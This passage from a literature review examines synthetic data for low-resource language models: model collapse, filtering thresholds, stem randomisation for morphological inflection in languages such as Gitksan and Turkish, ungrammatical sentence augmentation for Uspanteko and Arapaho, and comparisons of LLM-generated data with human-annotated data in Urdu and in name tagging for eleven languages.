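*Strong Model Collapse* concludes that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean an error that levels off instead of continuing to fall, which the p²c² term causes after a single round. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this literature, cites the complaint that "collapse" covers several distinct failures.

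Researchers still disagree about how permanent the damage from model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls recovery nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. But *A Tale of Tails* proves that in tasks where each input has one correct answer, even a small share of real data eventually makes the error fall again. In the same paper, Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, on 98% generated and 2% original text, and the original text greatly reduced the damage.

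An average score can hide losses in particular skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a Llama 3 model's performance on school mathematics skill by skill. After training on accumulated synthetic data, the model improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra. They then generated problems aimed at the weak skills and had a strong outside model check the answers. Training on these problems raised a small Qwen 3 model's average score on four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, while human data raised it to 71.9%.

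*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* offers a more hopeful result, a model in which successive generations can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset instead of decaying. This would be both good and bad for language documentation, because a grammar can become more regular by losing irregular forms that speakers use.

### When filtering is enough

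A filter can supply the outside information that a generator lacks. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how good it must be. They consider a task with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data. Let φ be the share of correct examples that the filter keeps and ψ the share of wrong ones. The downstream model learns the right labels if the generator's error rate is below

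p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Above that threshold it learns exactly the opposite. Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1, so the threshold is one half, which is majority rule.

In the affix example, 75% of the synthetic examples are wrong. With no gold data, the filter would have to keep wrong examples less than a third as often as correct ones for the correct ones to outnumber them. With the four gold examples, it would be enough to remove three of the nine Bs and none of the As, which leaves seven As and six Bs. But if the generator filters its own output and still favors B, it may keep all nine Bs and reject the three As, which is worse than no filter.

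Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a transformer that computes eigenvalues, a standard calculation on tables of numbers. Its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of problems. When it proposed 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that close for 60.4% of problems, but the model couldn't reliably pick it out, and its highest-rated candidate was that close only 19.2% of the time. A new model trained on ten million unfiltered answers did worse than the original model. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled.

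Feng and colleagues found that the stronger of two models was the worse filter for synthetic news summaries. They had Llama 2 generate the summaries, then compared selections made by Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but its selections were about as useful as random ones, while a model trained on Llama 2's selections outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn. Llama 2 was also given news articles that were missing from its original training set, so the process brought in outside information.

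*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) extends this theory for linear regression by letting the strictness of the filter and the noise in the synthetic data vary with the generator's error. It also cites experiments in which a filtered subset beat the full human-written dataset. Low-resource languages mostly lack the reliable automatic checks that mathematics and programming have.

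### One round of data from a stronger model

Yang and Nicolai generated data once, kept all their gold examples and used a generator far more capable than the downstream model. The results about endlessly repeated training on generated data and about discarding real data therefore don't apply to their experiment. Luo and colleagues also treat training on a single round of data from a stronger model as separate from model collapse.

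Whether the generator is stronger in the way that matters depends on the language. In *A Tale of Tails*, the error after n rounds is roughly

error ≈ T^(−c) + n · T₀^(−c)

where T is the number of synthetic examples, T₀ the number of real examples behind the generator, and c a positive constant that depends on how common rare items are. With one round and a T₀ far larger than T, the second term hardly matters. That describes GPT-4o writing German. For Gitksan, the relevant T₀ is the amount of Gitksan that GPT-4o has seen, which may be little more than the seeds in its prompt. The trillions of words it has read in other languages don't enter this term, except through what they suggest about languages in general.

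The same theory predicts that synthetic data helps when it is correct but narrow. Suppose a generator labels everything correctly but covers only the 1,000 most common patterns of a language. Under one plausible distribution of frequencies, and ignoring constant factors, 300 real examples alone give an error of about 0.15. Adding 3,000 synthetic examples lowers the error to 0.10, and adding 30,000 lowers it to 0.06. With still more synthetic data, the error levels off near 0.03 because the remaining patterns never appear in that data. At that point, a few hundred real examples of patterns ranked just below the top 1,000 would help more than another batch of synthetic ones. Examples of much rarer patterns would not remove the plateau.

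Most of these theorems assume that data is plentiful compared with the size of the model, but low-resource sequence models have far more parameters than training examples. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that bad synthetic data usually harms larger models more, but that this can reverse in very large models. Its simple formula for the error does not cover such models, so it can't predict how many wrong Gitksan words a small transformer would tolerate. It also doesn't account for the extra practice or reduced memorisation that even meaningless examples might provide.

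One experiment with a single round of synthetic data comes closer to practice, though it used English. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on question answering and story completion, and varied the diversity of the generated examples. At every level of diversity, models trained only on generated data did worse than models trained on the same amount of real data. Mixing moderately diverse generated examples into a small real dataset helped, as long as the generated examples resembled the real ones.

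## Experiments with deliberately meaningless or ungrammatical examples

A gain from synthetic data is weak evidence that the data is valid if nonsense would produce the same gain, as it often does. Since 2017, researchers have used made-up words to raise accuracy by more than 60 percentage points in some languages. Most of these experiments concern inflection, in which a model gets a word's dictionary form (the lemma) and some grammatical labels and has to write the inflected form. For example, *fizzle* plus the labels for a present participle should become *fizzling*. The models trained on this data are mostly small sequence models like Yang and Nicolai's, but the synthetic examples come from simple scripts or small networks, not from large language models.

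### How stem randomisation works

Silfverberg, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2017), in *Data Augmentation for Morphological Reinflection*, illustrate stem randomisation with *fizzle*. It has four steps.

1. Align the lemma with the inflected form, so that *fizzle* lines up with *fizzling*.
2. Find the longest unbroken string that they share, which is *fizzl*, and treat it as the stem.
3. Replace the stem with random letters from the language's alphabet, such as *sfkekgivlof*.
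4. Put back what was left over on each side. The lemma becomes *sfkekgivlofe* and the participle *sfkekgivlofing*, with the same grammatical labels as before.

Neither word exists or looks like English, but the relation between them is correct because English verbs ending in *-e* drop the *e* before *-ing*.

*Pushing the Limits of Low-Resource Morphological Inflection* (Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2019) refined the second and third steps. Its script counts any run of three or more matching letters as part of the stem, so a stem can have a gap. For example, the Swiss German participle of *schwimmen* ("swim") is *gschwommen*. The script treats both *schw* and *mmen* as stem, and the invented word keeps the change from *i* to *o*. The script also keeps the first and last letter of each run and replaces only the letters between them.

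Both versions assume that inflection adds something to a stem that stays mostly the same. Anastasopoulos and Neubig warn that neither suits words like Spanish *ir* ("go"), whose past form is *fue*, or Indonesian plurals, which repeat the whole word (*kuda*, "horse"; *kuda-kuda*, "horses").

### Large gains from nonsense words

Silfverberg and colleagues used the method in a 2017 competition covering 52 languages. In the hardest setting, they had 100 gold examples per language and added 4,900 invented ones. Without the invented examples, their models got between 0% and 1% of the test words right. With them, average accuracy was 45.74%, compared with 37.90% for the organisers' non-neural baseline. The method still scored below the baseline in eight languages, including Navajo (11.70% against 19.00%).

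Anastasopoulos and Neubig generated 10,000 invented examples for each language. They tested 100 language pairs, each matching a low-resource language, usually with about 100 gold examples, with a larger language whose gold data was also used for training. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.1%. The median barely changed (67.0% before, 66.6% after), so most of the gain must have come from pairs on which the model had done badly.

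Many of those paired unrelated languages. For 15 low-resource languages with a single partner, usually a distant one, the invented words raised average accuracy from 31.7% to 67.8%. Quechua, paired with Swahili, rose from 14.2% to 92.1%. With the invented words and no partner language, the average was 68.6%, so 10,000 real examples from another language did not raise the average. Accuracy fell for some languages, including Murrinh-patha, an Australian language paired with English, which dropped from 36% to 6%.

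The amount of training probably doesn't explain these gains. When Anastasopoulos and Neubig left out the invented words, they repeated the gold examples to match the number of examples from the larger language. But the comparison is still flawed, because they also made invented words from the development examples, a separate gold set of 50 to 100 words for most languages. The augmented models may therefore have trained on some real endings that the other models never saw.

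### Practice at copying

Inflecting a word mostly means copying it. A neural network has no built-in ability to copy a string, and it may not learn to do so reliably from 100 examples.

Bergmanis, Kann and colleagues (2017), in *Training Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Morphological Inflection*, tested how much training a model to copy text helps it learn inflection. They trained the model on 1,000 gold examples of inflection and also on copying random strings of 4 to 12 letters. With 16,000 random strings, average accuracy over 50 languages rose from 70.52% to 80.40%. With 16,000 real words from Wikipedia instead, it rose to 81.20%, so real vocabulary accounted for less than one point of the nearly 11-point gain.

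Gold data from related languages did no better than random strings either. Bergmanis and colleagues got an average accuracy of 76.89% when they trained one model on a whole family of languages, such as ten Slavic ones. The average was 77.77% when they replaced the examples from the related languages with the same number of random strings.

Bergmanis and colleagues' most useful experiment for judging synthetic data used examples of doubtful quality. A program searched Wikipedia for pairs of words that looked like a lemma and its inflected form, and guessed the grammatical labels. Adding up to 4,000 of these pairs helped about as much as adding the same number of random strings. This improvement was not evidence that the pairs were mostly correct. When the researchers replaced about 500 gold examples per language with mined pairs that had the same labels, accuracy fell by about 10%, so the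 mined pairs were not as good as gold.

Adding examples tests something different from replacing them. When researchers add examples, the model can still learn the right forms from the gold data, and the additions can help just by giving it more strings to copy. Bergmanis and colleagues also marked the mined pairs with a special label, which probably limited the damage. When researchers replace gold examples, the model has to learn the grammar from the replacements. Yang and Nicolai only added words. Replacing some of the gold Natügu words with GPT-4o's would have been an easy way to test whether GPT-4o's words were any good.

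Copying practice could also account for part of their gain, since segmentation involves even more copying than inflection. To turn *hahla'lsdi'y* into *hahla'lst-'y*, the model copies nearly every letter, changes one or two and inserts a boundary. Extra words would give it practice at copying even if their boundaries were wrong. However, GPT-4o reused stems from the gold data, so the words it generated contained fewer unfamiliar strings than random words would.

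Liu and Hulden (2022), in *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?*, examined how badly models copy words they have not seen. The title refers to a 1958 experiment in which the psychologist Jean Berko asked children for the plural of made-up words such as *wug*. Liu and Hulden took 100 common words in each of six languages, trained a transformer on all the inflected forms of those words, and tested it on different words. They compared this model with one trained on the usual competition data, which has only about 1,000 forms but from hundreds of different words. The table shows accuracy in percent.

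| Language | Trained on about 1,000 forms of many words | Trained on all forms of 100 words | The same, plus 2,000 invented examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 79.50 | 16.22 | 54.20 |
| Finnish | 75.60 | 5.72 | 68.50 |
| German | 70.78 | 9.00 | 62.62 |
| Russian | 77.96 | 19.00 | 69.26 |
| Spanish | 89.94 | 32.44 | 91.94 |
| Turkish | 88.14 | 32.23 | 70.31 |

The Finnish model in the middle column had 7,136 training examples, seven times as many as the model on its left, but got almost everything wrong because its examples lacked a variety of stems. Overlap between training and test words can't explain the failure, since only about 3% of the test words occur in training even in the usual Finnish data. Complicated grammar isn't the reason either. Liu and Hulden repeated the test in six African languages, with datasets that contain only very regular inflections. Swahili accuracy fell from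 99% when the test words also appeared in training to 45% when they did not, and rose to 97% with invented examples.

Liu and Hulden suspected that the model could not copy unseen stems, rare letters, rare letter sequences, or some combination of these. To find out, they tried five kinds of extra data, with 2,000 examples of each. One consisted of the lemmas of the development and test words, which the model only had to copy. This greatly improved its ability to inflect those words, although it had still seen none of their inflected forms. In most languages, the best results came from a variant of stem randomisation that built new stems from two- to four-letter pieces of real words instead of single letters, so German *gleichen* and *gleichest* became *eizientsatin* and *eizientsatist*. Liu and Hulden conclude that all the suspected copying problems play a part.

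### False links between stems and endings

Samir and Silfverberg (2023), in *Understanding Compositional Data Augmentation in Typologically Diverse Morphological Inflection*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. A small training set contains many coincidental patterns. If its only past-tense verbs are *walked* and *talked*, a model may learn that *-ed* belongs after *alk*. Stem randomisation removes this coincidence by attaching *-ed* to hundreds of unrelated strings.

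They state this as a theorem. Let X be the lemma, Y the inflected form and T the grammatical labels, and divide both words into a stem and an affix (here *fizzl* and *-e* for X, *fizzl* and *-ing* for Y). The probability of an inflected form can always be split into two factors:

P(Y | X, T) = P(Y_stem | X, T) · P(Y_affix | Y_stem, X, T)

In the invented examples, the stem is random. It therefore contains no information about the labels or about the lemma's ending, so T and X_affix drop out of the first factor. The affix in turn does not depend on either stem, so both stems drop out of the second. As the number of invented examples grows without limit, the training data approaches

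P(Y | X, T) = P(Y_stem | X_stem) · P(Y_affix | X_affix, T)

The first factor is copying, and the second is the choice of an ending, which now depends only on the grammatical labels and the ending of the lemma. A model that learns the two separately can combine any stem with any ending. The proof assumes that the script replaces every letter of the stem. In practice, it replaces each letter with a probability of one half, so some of the old links between stems and endings remain.

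Samir and Silfverberg tested adding invented words to the training data for Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Georgian, Navajo, Spanish and Turkish, with 100 gold examples of each language and a test set of unseen words. Without the invented words, accuracy was below 10% in every language. The best augmented models for Georgian and Spanish got more than half of the test words right.

They also compared ways of selecting 128 to 2,048 examples from a pool of 10,000 invented ones. Selecting the examples that were easiest for the first model worked poorly. Those were mostly words in which the script had changed few letters, so the coincidences remained. They argue that this counts against the copying explanation, because any selection of invented words should teach copying about equally well. That doesn't quite follow, since a stem with one changed letter also gives less practice at copying unfamiliar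 strings. A better argument against copying as the whole explanation is Liu and Hulden's finding that invented inflected forms usually help more than invented strings to copy.

Samir and Silfverberg also tried label smoothing, a standard way to keep a model from becoming overconfident in its training answers. In preliminary experiments it did not change accuracy on unseen words, which suggests that the invented words do more than discourage memorisation in general.

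Some links between stems and endings are real, however, and stem randomisation removes those too. In Turkish, the vowels of an ending must match those of the stem, a rule called vowel harmony, so *daların* is a possible word but *dalerin* is not. When the script replaces a vowel in the stem and leaves the ending unchanged, it often creates words that break this rule.

The harm appeared with Samir and Silfverberg's best method for choosing examples, which drew evenly from the grammatical categories and, within each, took the words for which the first model's predictions were least certain. Compared with random selection from the same pool, this method raised accuracy by 4.8 points in Georgian, 2.5 in Bengali, and between 0.4 and 1.3 in Arabic, Navajo and Spanish. It lowered accuracy in the two languages with vowel harmony, by 1.9 points in Turkish and 0.9 in Finnish.

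Even in Turkish and Finnish, invented words were much better than none. But the Turkish model had lower confidence on words that broke vowel harmony than on words that obeyed it, so the selection favoured words that broke it. The same could happen to anyone who filters a language model's output for difficult or surprising examples. If nobody on the team reads the language, they may not be able to tell whether an example is surprising because it is informative or because it is wrong.

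### More realistic stems

Results are mixed on whether made-up stems help more when they look like real words. Silfverberg and colleagues generated stems with simple statistical models of which letters follow which. These stems looked more natural, but to their surprise, accuracy was lower than with uniformly random letters. Liu and Hulden, however, got their best results with pieces of real words.

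The theorem suggests an untested way to reconcile these findings. The statistical model chose each stem according to how well it fitted between the existing prefix and suffix, so the stem again depended on the affixes, which random letters avoid. Liu and Hulden drew their pieces at random, without regard to the ending, so the stems looked more natural but remained independent of the affixes.

Wasserman (2022), in *Modeling the Graphotactics of Low-Resource Languages Using Sequential GANs*, generated examples with a neural model called a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce imitations and the other to distinguish them from real examples. Wasserman trained a GAN on 100 real stems in each of 13 languages and used it to make 10,000 invented examples per language. Wasserman otherwise followed Anastasopoulos and Neubig's procedure and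 trained the same downstream model on each set.

The average edit distance from the correct answer was 2.36 characters without any invented words, 1.31 with random stems, 1.48 with stems from a simple model of three-letter sequences, and 4.54 with the GAN's stems. Adding the GAN's examples was worse than adding nothing in all 13 languages, and on average it cut accuracy to a fifth.

Wasserman concludes that 100 examples are too few for a GAN to learn from, and that the GAN gave the downstream model new but misleading information. A lack of variety may have been part of the problem. At an early stage, the Kashubian generator mostly wrote strings like *şşşşşşşşşş*, and Wasserman had to cut runs of repeated letters from the final output. A downstream model that sees the same few sequences thousands of times may learn to write them instead of copying its input. Wasserman didn't measure how varied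 the stems were, so this explanation is a guess.

The experiment shows that quantity alone can't explain the success of random stems. Both sets had 10,000 examples with real endings attached to made-up stems, but one nearly halved the average edit distance and the other nearly doubled it.

### A lost plural in Gitksan

The clearest case of a model learning a false rule from synthetic data comes from an experiment on Gitksan. In *One Wug, Two Wug+s*, Samir and Silfverberg (2022) trained one transformer on 1,365 pairs of Gitksan word forms and another on the same pairs plus 10,000 invented ones. They tested both models on 131 forms of words absent from the training data and on 125 new forms of words the models had seen in some other form.

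Adding invented words to the training data raised accuracy on unseen words but lowered it on partly seen ones. The model trained without them had nearly 50% lower accuracy on unseen words than on partly seen ones, while the gap was only 10% for the model trained with them. A single test set mixing both kinds of word might have shown a gain, a loss or no change, depending on the proportions.

To find out why, Samir and Silfverberg looked at plurals. Some Gitksan verbs have a plural stem that is unrelated to the singular. "Laugh" is *tk'esxw* in the singular and *hap* in the plural, and *hapdiit* is one of its plural forms. A model can't predict *hapdiit* from *tk'esxw*, but if it starts from *hap*, it only has to add *-diit*. For each of 95 such forms, they checked whether the model was more confident when it started from a plural form than from a singular one. On a scale where 1 is perfect,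 the augmented model scored 0.89 and the plain model 0.52. Apparently, the plain model had memorised whole words, while the augmented one had learned to prefer adding an ending to a stem.

So the preference for endings was useful even for these irregular verbs. But it greatly reduced accuracy on reduplication, in which a word forms its plural by repeating all or part of itself. For example, the plural of *dew* ("freeze") is *dewdew*. Of the 12 reduplicated forms in the test sets, the plain model got 11 right (92%) and the augmented model got 3 (25%). Twelve words is a very small sample, but the difference is statistically significant, with p about 0.02 even in the least favourable case, by the same paired test as for the Gitksan segmentation results.

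This happens because the script compares *dew* with *dewdew* and takes one *dew* for the stem and the other for a prefix. It then replaces the stem and produces pairs such as *txu* and *dewtxu*, where the correct plural would be *txutxu*. Every word that the script makes from *dew* and *dewdew* fits a Gitksan plural prefix *dew-* rather than a repeated stem. Because the errors are consistent, they can outweigh a handful of gold examples, as in the earlier calculation with forms A and B.

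The script also gets sound changes wrong. In Gitksan, *k* becomes *g* between vowels, so *ayook* with the ending *-'m* becomes *ayooga'm*. Because the *k* has changed, the script treats it as part of the ending and *ayoo* as the stem. With the new stem *dap*, it produces *dapk* and *dapga'm*, where *k* becomes *g* even though it follows a consonant. Samir and Silfverberg suggest that such errors, along with the reduplication problem, may explain the lower scores on partly seen words. In their English example, the script removes the shared *like* from *like* and *liked*, and can then produce *mar* with the past tense *mard*.

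An average score would have hidden most of this. The eight reduplicated plurals that the augmented model no longer got right are only about 3% of the 256 test forms, so gains on ordinary words can easily outweigh them. These errors would still be serious for a linguist documenting Gitksan or a student using the model for plural exercises.

GPT-4o would probably recognise *dewdew* as a repetition, since many languages have the same pattern. But in a language that was rare in its training data, it also has to infer where a stem ends and why a consonant has changed. If it gets either wrong, it may make the same mistake in every word it writes for that stem.

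### Ungrammatical sentences in Uspanteko and Arapaho

All of these experiments deal with single words. In their 2025 study of Uspanteko and Arapaho, Groshan and colleagues tested whole sentences and compared nonsense additions directly with grammatical ones. They wanted to know whether it is worth having an expert make sure that synthetic examples are correct. They had no expert in either language, so the first author, a trained linguist, spent nearly 200 hours over more than a year studying grammars and dictionaries to write correct sentences.

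They altered gold sentences in the following ways, changing the translation and the glosses to match. The examples are in English for readability.

| Method | Language | Example | Meant to be grammatical? | New sentences per gold sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word at the start | Both | "Mule deer I almost ran into that skunk" | No | 20 |
| Common conjunction, adverb or interjection at the start | Both | "Gee whiz I almost ran into that skunk" | Yes | 20 |
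| Shuffled word order | Arapaho | "That skunk I almost ran into" | Yes | 10 |
| Changed verb aspect | Uspanteko | "They had to do everything" for "They have to do everything" | Yes | 0.3 |
| Any word deleted | Uspanteko | "They have to everything" | No | 0.2 |
| Any word except a verb deleted | Uspanteko | "They have to do" | Yes | 0.2 |
| A word repeated | Uspanteko | "They have to do do everything" | No | 0.3 |

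The downstream model was a version of ByT5 with 300 million parameters. Groshan and colleagues trained it on three tasks per language: translating into Spanish or English, translating back, and writing glosses. They used 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 gold sentences, or all of them (9,096 for Uspanteko and 41,824 for Arapaho), and tried every combination of methods. With three random seeds for each setting, they trained 960 models per task for Uspanteko and 120 for Arapaho.

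These experiments control for the amount of training better than most of this literature does. Each augmented model trained on synthetic sentences first and then on gold ones. The unaugmented models trained for the same number of steps but used gold data in both phases. Extra updates therefore can't explain any gain from augmentation, which would require the synthetic sentences to be more useful than further training on the gold ones.

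The scores are in chrF, which is like chrF++ but ignores whole-word matches. Groshan and colleagues preferred it because many Arapaho sentences have very few, very long words. The next table shows the average change in score from adding each method, across all training sizes and all combinations of the other methods.

| Task | Random word | Common conjunction or interjection | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
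| Uspanteko to Spanish | +0.10 | +0.39 | |
| Spanish to Uspanteko | +0.33 | +0.67 | |
| Uspanteko glossing | +0.99 | +0.80 | |
| Arapaho to English | +0.56 | +0.79 | −1.09 |
| English to Arapaho | −0.03 | +0.65 | −1.11 |
| Arapaho glossing | +2.57 | +2.96 | −1.43 |

Random words helped in five of the six tasks. Common opening words helped in all six, and helped more than random words in all four translation tasks. However, these differences are between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and results for a single setting varied by about that much or more between runs. The advantage is believable only because it appears in all four translation tasks.

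The averages for Arapaho translation also make the methods look better than they did when used alone. Random words alone lowered the score in seven of ten translation settings. They probably look better in the averages because half of the combinations included shuffled sentences, and adding anything else made the shuffled sentences a smaller part of the training set. In Uspanteko, random words alone scored above the baseline in 13 of 15 settings.

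Most of the other Uspanteko methods did poorly when used alone. Changing the verb's aspect is perhaps closest to what a language model would be asked to do, because it puts a new, correct form of a verb in a real sentence. It lowered the score in 10 of 15 settings. But this method made only three new sentences for every ten gold ones, whereas inserting a word made 200, so comparing their scores partly compares how much variety they added. Groshan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It doesn't affect the comparison between random and common opening words, because both methods made 20 sentences from each gold one.

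### Correct but unusual sentences

The most surprising result is that adding shuffled sentences lowered the score in every translation setting that Groshan and colleagues tried. Arapaho has free word order, so all of these sentences should be grammatical. With 1,000 gold sentences, the Arapaho-to-English score fell by almost 6 points from a baseline of 22.2.

Adding shuffled sentences lowered the chrF score for English to Arapaho from 30.0 to 29.0. A model trained on shuffled sentences might produce the right words in a correct but unusual order, which chrF would penalise, so the researchers also calculated a score that ignores word order. That score fell from 30.9 to 29.9, so the model was also choosing worse words, not only ordering them differently.

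Groshan and colleagues conclude that being grammatical isn't enough for synthetic examples, which also have to resemble the sentences speakers produce without being too similar to the gold data. Even in languages with free word order, speakers prefer some orders to others. Many real sentences begin with a word or phrase like "well" or "gee whiz", and adding more of them trains the model on a pattern that also appears in the test data.

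That explains why common opening words beat random ones, but not why random ones helped at all, since few real sentences begin with an irrelevant phrase like "mule deer". Random words may have helped partly because each comes with its own translation and gloss, always in the same position, while the rest of the sentence stays intact. The sentence is absurd, but each word still has the right counterpart. Similarly, *sfkekgivlofe* and *sfkekgivlofing* are not words but are correctly related to each other, whereas the relation between *txu* and *dewtxu* is wrong.

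If this is right, how plausible a synthetic example looks is a poor guide to its value. A generator could write a natural Gitksan word but segment it wrongly, which would do more harm than a string of random letters with the boundary in the right place. Natural but rare combinations also carry a risk. Even if GPT-4o's random combinations of Natügu morphemes were all possible words, speakers might hardly ever use many of them.

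Groshan and colleagues caution that their test rewards a model for doing what is usual in the collection it was trained on, because they drew the test sentences at random from that same collection. They suggest that for low-resource translation, a grammatical but unusual sentence may be preferable to what the test rewards. The score that ignores word order addresses only part of this problem, since it gives no credit for a correct synonym or a rare but valid verb form. It also doesn't show whether a model trained on shuffled sentences would be better at understanding Arapaho speakers who use an unusual order. A test made up of such sentences could have measured this.

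Groshan and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the language well enough to design grammatical augmentations could help more by collecting and annotating real sentences. With 100 gold sentences, one of the best combinations of methods added 8.8 points to the Uspanteko glossing score of 18.4. With all 9,096 gold sentences, the same combination added 0.4 points. Going from 100 to 500 gold sentences, without any synthetic data, added 35.5 points.

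## Comparisons with human annotation in name tagging and text classification

Groshan and colleagues advise collecting more real sentences, assuming that a human-made example helps more than a generated one. Studies of name tagging and text classification test this by training the same model on each kind of data. With equal numbers of examples, the model usually performs better when trained on human-labelled data, often by a wide margin. Generated examples can still look useful or useless depending on the baseline they are compared with.

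### Three baselines in one Urdu experiment

*Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification*, from November 2026, includes all the common baselines. Its models classify the relation between two Urdu passages as one of 13 types, such as cause or contrast. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the synthetic pairs. The table shows accuracy for XLM-RoBERTa, a model used in many of these studies and pretrained on about 100 languages.

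| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common relation) | 28.8 |
| Human-labelled English pairs | 42.9 |
| 6,421 synthetic Urdu pairs | 42.0 |
| 69,395 synthetic Urdu pairs | 44.2 |
| 6,421 human-verified Urdu pairs | 68.2 |

The smaller synthetic set scored 13 points higher than no data, about the same as transfer from English, and 26 points lower than the same amount of human-verified data. With three other downstream models, synthetic data scored two to four points higher than transfer. Making the synthetic set eleven times larger added only about two points.

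The human-verified pairs come from real news and Wikipedia text, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 labelled them first. Two annotators then reviewed the pairs on which the models agreed. The same two models therefore contributed to both datasets, so the large difference must come from the real text, the human review, or both. The researchers kept no record of how many labels the annotators changed, so the effect of the review is unknown. The human-verified training pairs also come from the same sources as the test pairs, which gives them an advantage.

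This experiment replaced gold data with synthetic data, whereas Yang and Nicolai added synthetic data to gold data, so the large difference here doesn't rule out a gain in their setup.

### Name tagging in eleven languages

Kamath and Vajjala compared synthetic and human-labelled data for name tagging. One Danish sentence in their data is *Lars Løkke Rasmussen besøgte firmaet i Odense.* ("Lars Løkke Rasmussen visited the company in Odense."). Its tags, including one for the full stop, are 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 0. Here 1 marks the first word of a person's name, 2 marks each later word of that name, 5 marks the first word of a place name, and 0 marks everything else.

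They tested three generators: GPT-4.1 from April 2025 and two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 32B. Each prompt asked for 20 new sentences, so the 250 prompts per language in the published version could produce at most 5,000. (An earlier draft gave 500 prompts, which would make the maximum 10,000, not the 5,000 it stated.)

On average, 82.6% of GPT-4.1's sentences were in a usable format, compared with 59.7% for Llama and 11.1% for Aya. In Kamath and Vajjala's draft, the figures were 97% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, 59.3% for Llama and 11.7% for Aya.

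The downstream model was XLM-RoBERTa large. In the "from scratch" setting, it trained for name tagging only on data in the target language. In the other setting, it trained first on gold data in a related language, such as Swahili for Kinyarwanda or Swedish for Danish, and then on data in the target language.

Kamath and Vajjala conclude that even 100 human-annotated sentences can produce a better model than much larger synthetic sets. The next table covers the four languages for which they list scores with 100 human-annotated sentences. Scores are F1 out of 100, calculated over names instead of morphemes.

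| Language | GPT-4.1 sentences | From scratch, GPT-4.1 | From scratch, 100 gold | After transfer, GPT-4.1 | After transfer, 100 gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 3,473 | 53 | 48 | 55 | 76 |
| Kinyarwanda | 2,683 | 47 | 7 | 50 | 61 |
| Yoruba | 4,187 | 37 | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Kannada | 4,899 | 0 | 49 | 43 | 79 |

The claim holds in all four languages after transfer, but only in Kannada when models are trained from scratch. Kannada is a weak example of human annotation because its "gold" training set comes from an automatic alignment of parallel texts, and only its test set is fully manual.

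The from-scratch comparison is also unfair to the small gold sets. Kamath and Vajjala always trained for ten passes with a batch size of 16. A model trained on 100 gold sentences therefore got about 70 updates, while the one trained on 2,683 synthetic Kinyarwanda sentences got about 1,680. A score of 7 may mean that the model had barely started to learn the task.

Some scores for models trained from scratch are also unstable. Between the draft and the published version, the score for 4,303 gold Swedish sentences rose from 58 to 87, and the score for 100 gold Kinyarwanda sentences fell from 26 to 7. A change of generator cannot explain these differences, because the gold data did not come from a generator. After transfer, scores with gold data changed by at most six points between versions. The advantage of gold data is much larger than that in Igbo, Kinyarwanda and Kannada, but it is only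 four points in Yoruba.

Models trained on full-sized gold sets of 4,000 to 5,000 human-annotated sentences scored higher than those trained on synthetic data in every comparison. The smallest difference was in Danish, where models trained from scratch scored 79 with GPT-4.1's sentences and 83 with gold sentences. For most languages, scores levelled off after about 1,000 synthetic sentences. In Igbo, the score after transfer was 55 with either 100 or 3,473 synthetic sentences.

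### When a related language is already available

Kamath and Vajjala report that, in every language except Yoruba and Swahili, a model that had learned only from the related language scored lower after training on synthetic data. When training started from scratch, synthetic data turned a useless model into a fairly good one, but anyone who measured only that setting would miss that a better model was available without synthetic data.

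The transferred model was hard to improve, since even gold data raised its score only in Kinyarwanda and Yoruba. But synthetic data could lower the score much more than gold data, which did little harm. In Kannada, the model scored 75 after training on 100 sentences from GPT-4.1 and 43 after training on 4,899. This decline suggests that GPT-4.1's errors were consistent rather than random.

One possible cause is the tag format. The printed prompt doesn't explain what the numbers mean, so GPT-4.1 had to infer their meanings from ten random sentences. This may also help explain the Slovak results, where synthetic data scored only 29 in both settings and gold data scored 77 or more. Kamath and Vajjala did not examine the tags closely enough to confirm this.

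GPT-4.1 was also a much worse generator than GPT-4 Turbo for the four Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu). Trained from scratch on nearly 5,000 synthetic sentences each, models scored between 56 and 67 with GPT-4 Turbo's data and between 0 and 25 with GPT-4.1's. A newer model is evidently not always a better generator, at least with an unchanged prompt.

### An automatic dataset as the competitor

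Synthetic data does better against WikiANN, a name-tagging dataset that software built from links between Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1's data gave higher scores in six of the eleven languages, which were Danish, Swedish, Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo and Kinyarwanda. In Swedish, training from scratch on GPT-4.1's data gave a score of 69, while training on almost five times as many WikiANN sentences gave 36. In Swahili, with 1,000 sentences from each source, the scores were 74 for GPT-4.1's data and 50 for WikiANN. WikiANN gave higher scores in Slovak and generally in the Dravidian languages.

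Kamath and Vajjala therefore recommend synthetic data as a reasonable choice when no labelled data exists. Their experiment doesn't quite test that situation, because each of the 250 prompts contained ten freshly drawn gold sentences. Together, the prompts for each language included about 2,000 or more different gold sentences, which a team could instead train on directly. A team with only ten annotated sentences would have to use the same ten in every prompt and would probably get less varied data.

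### Tagging and parsing in 2026

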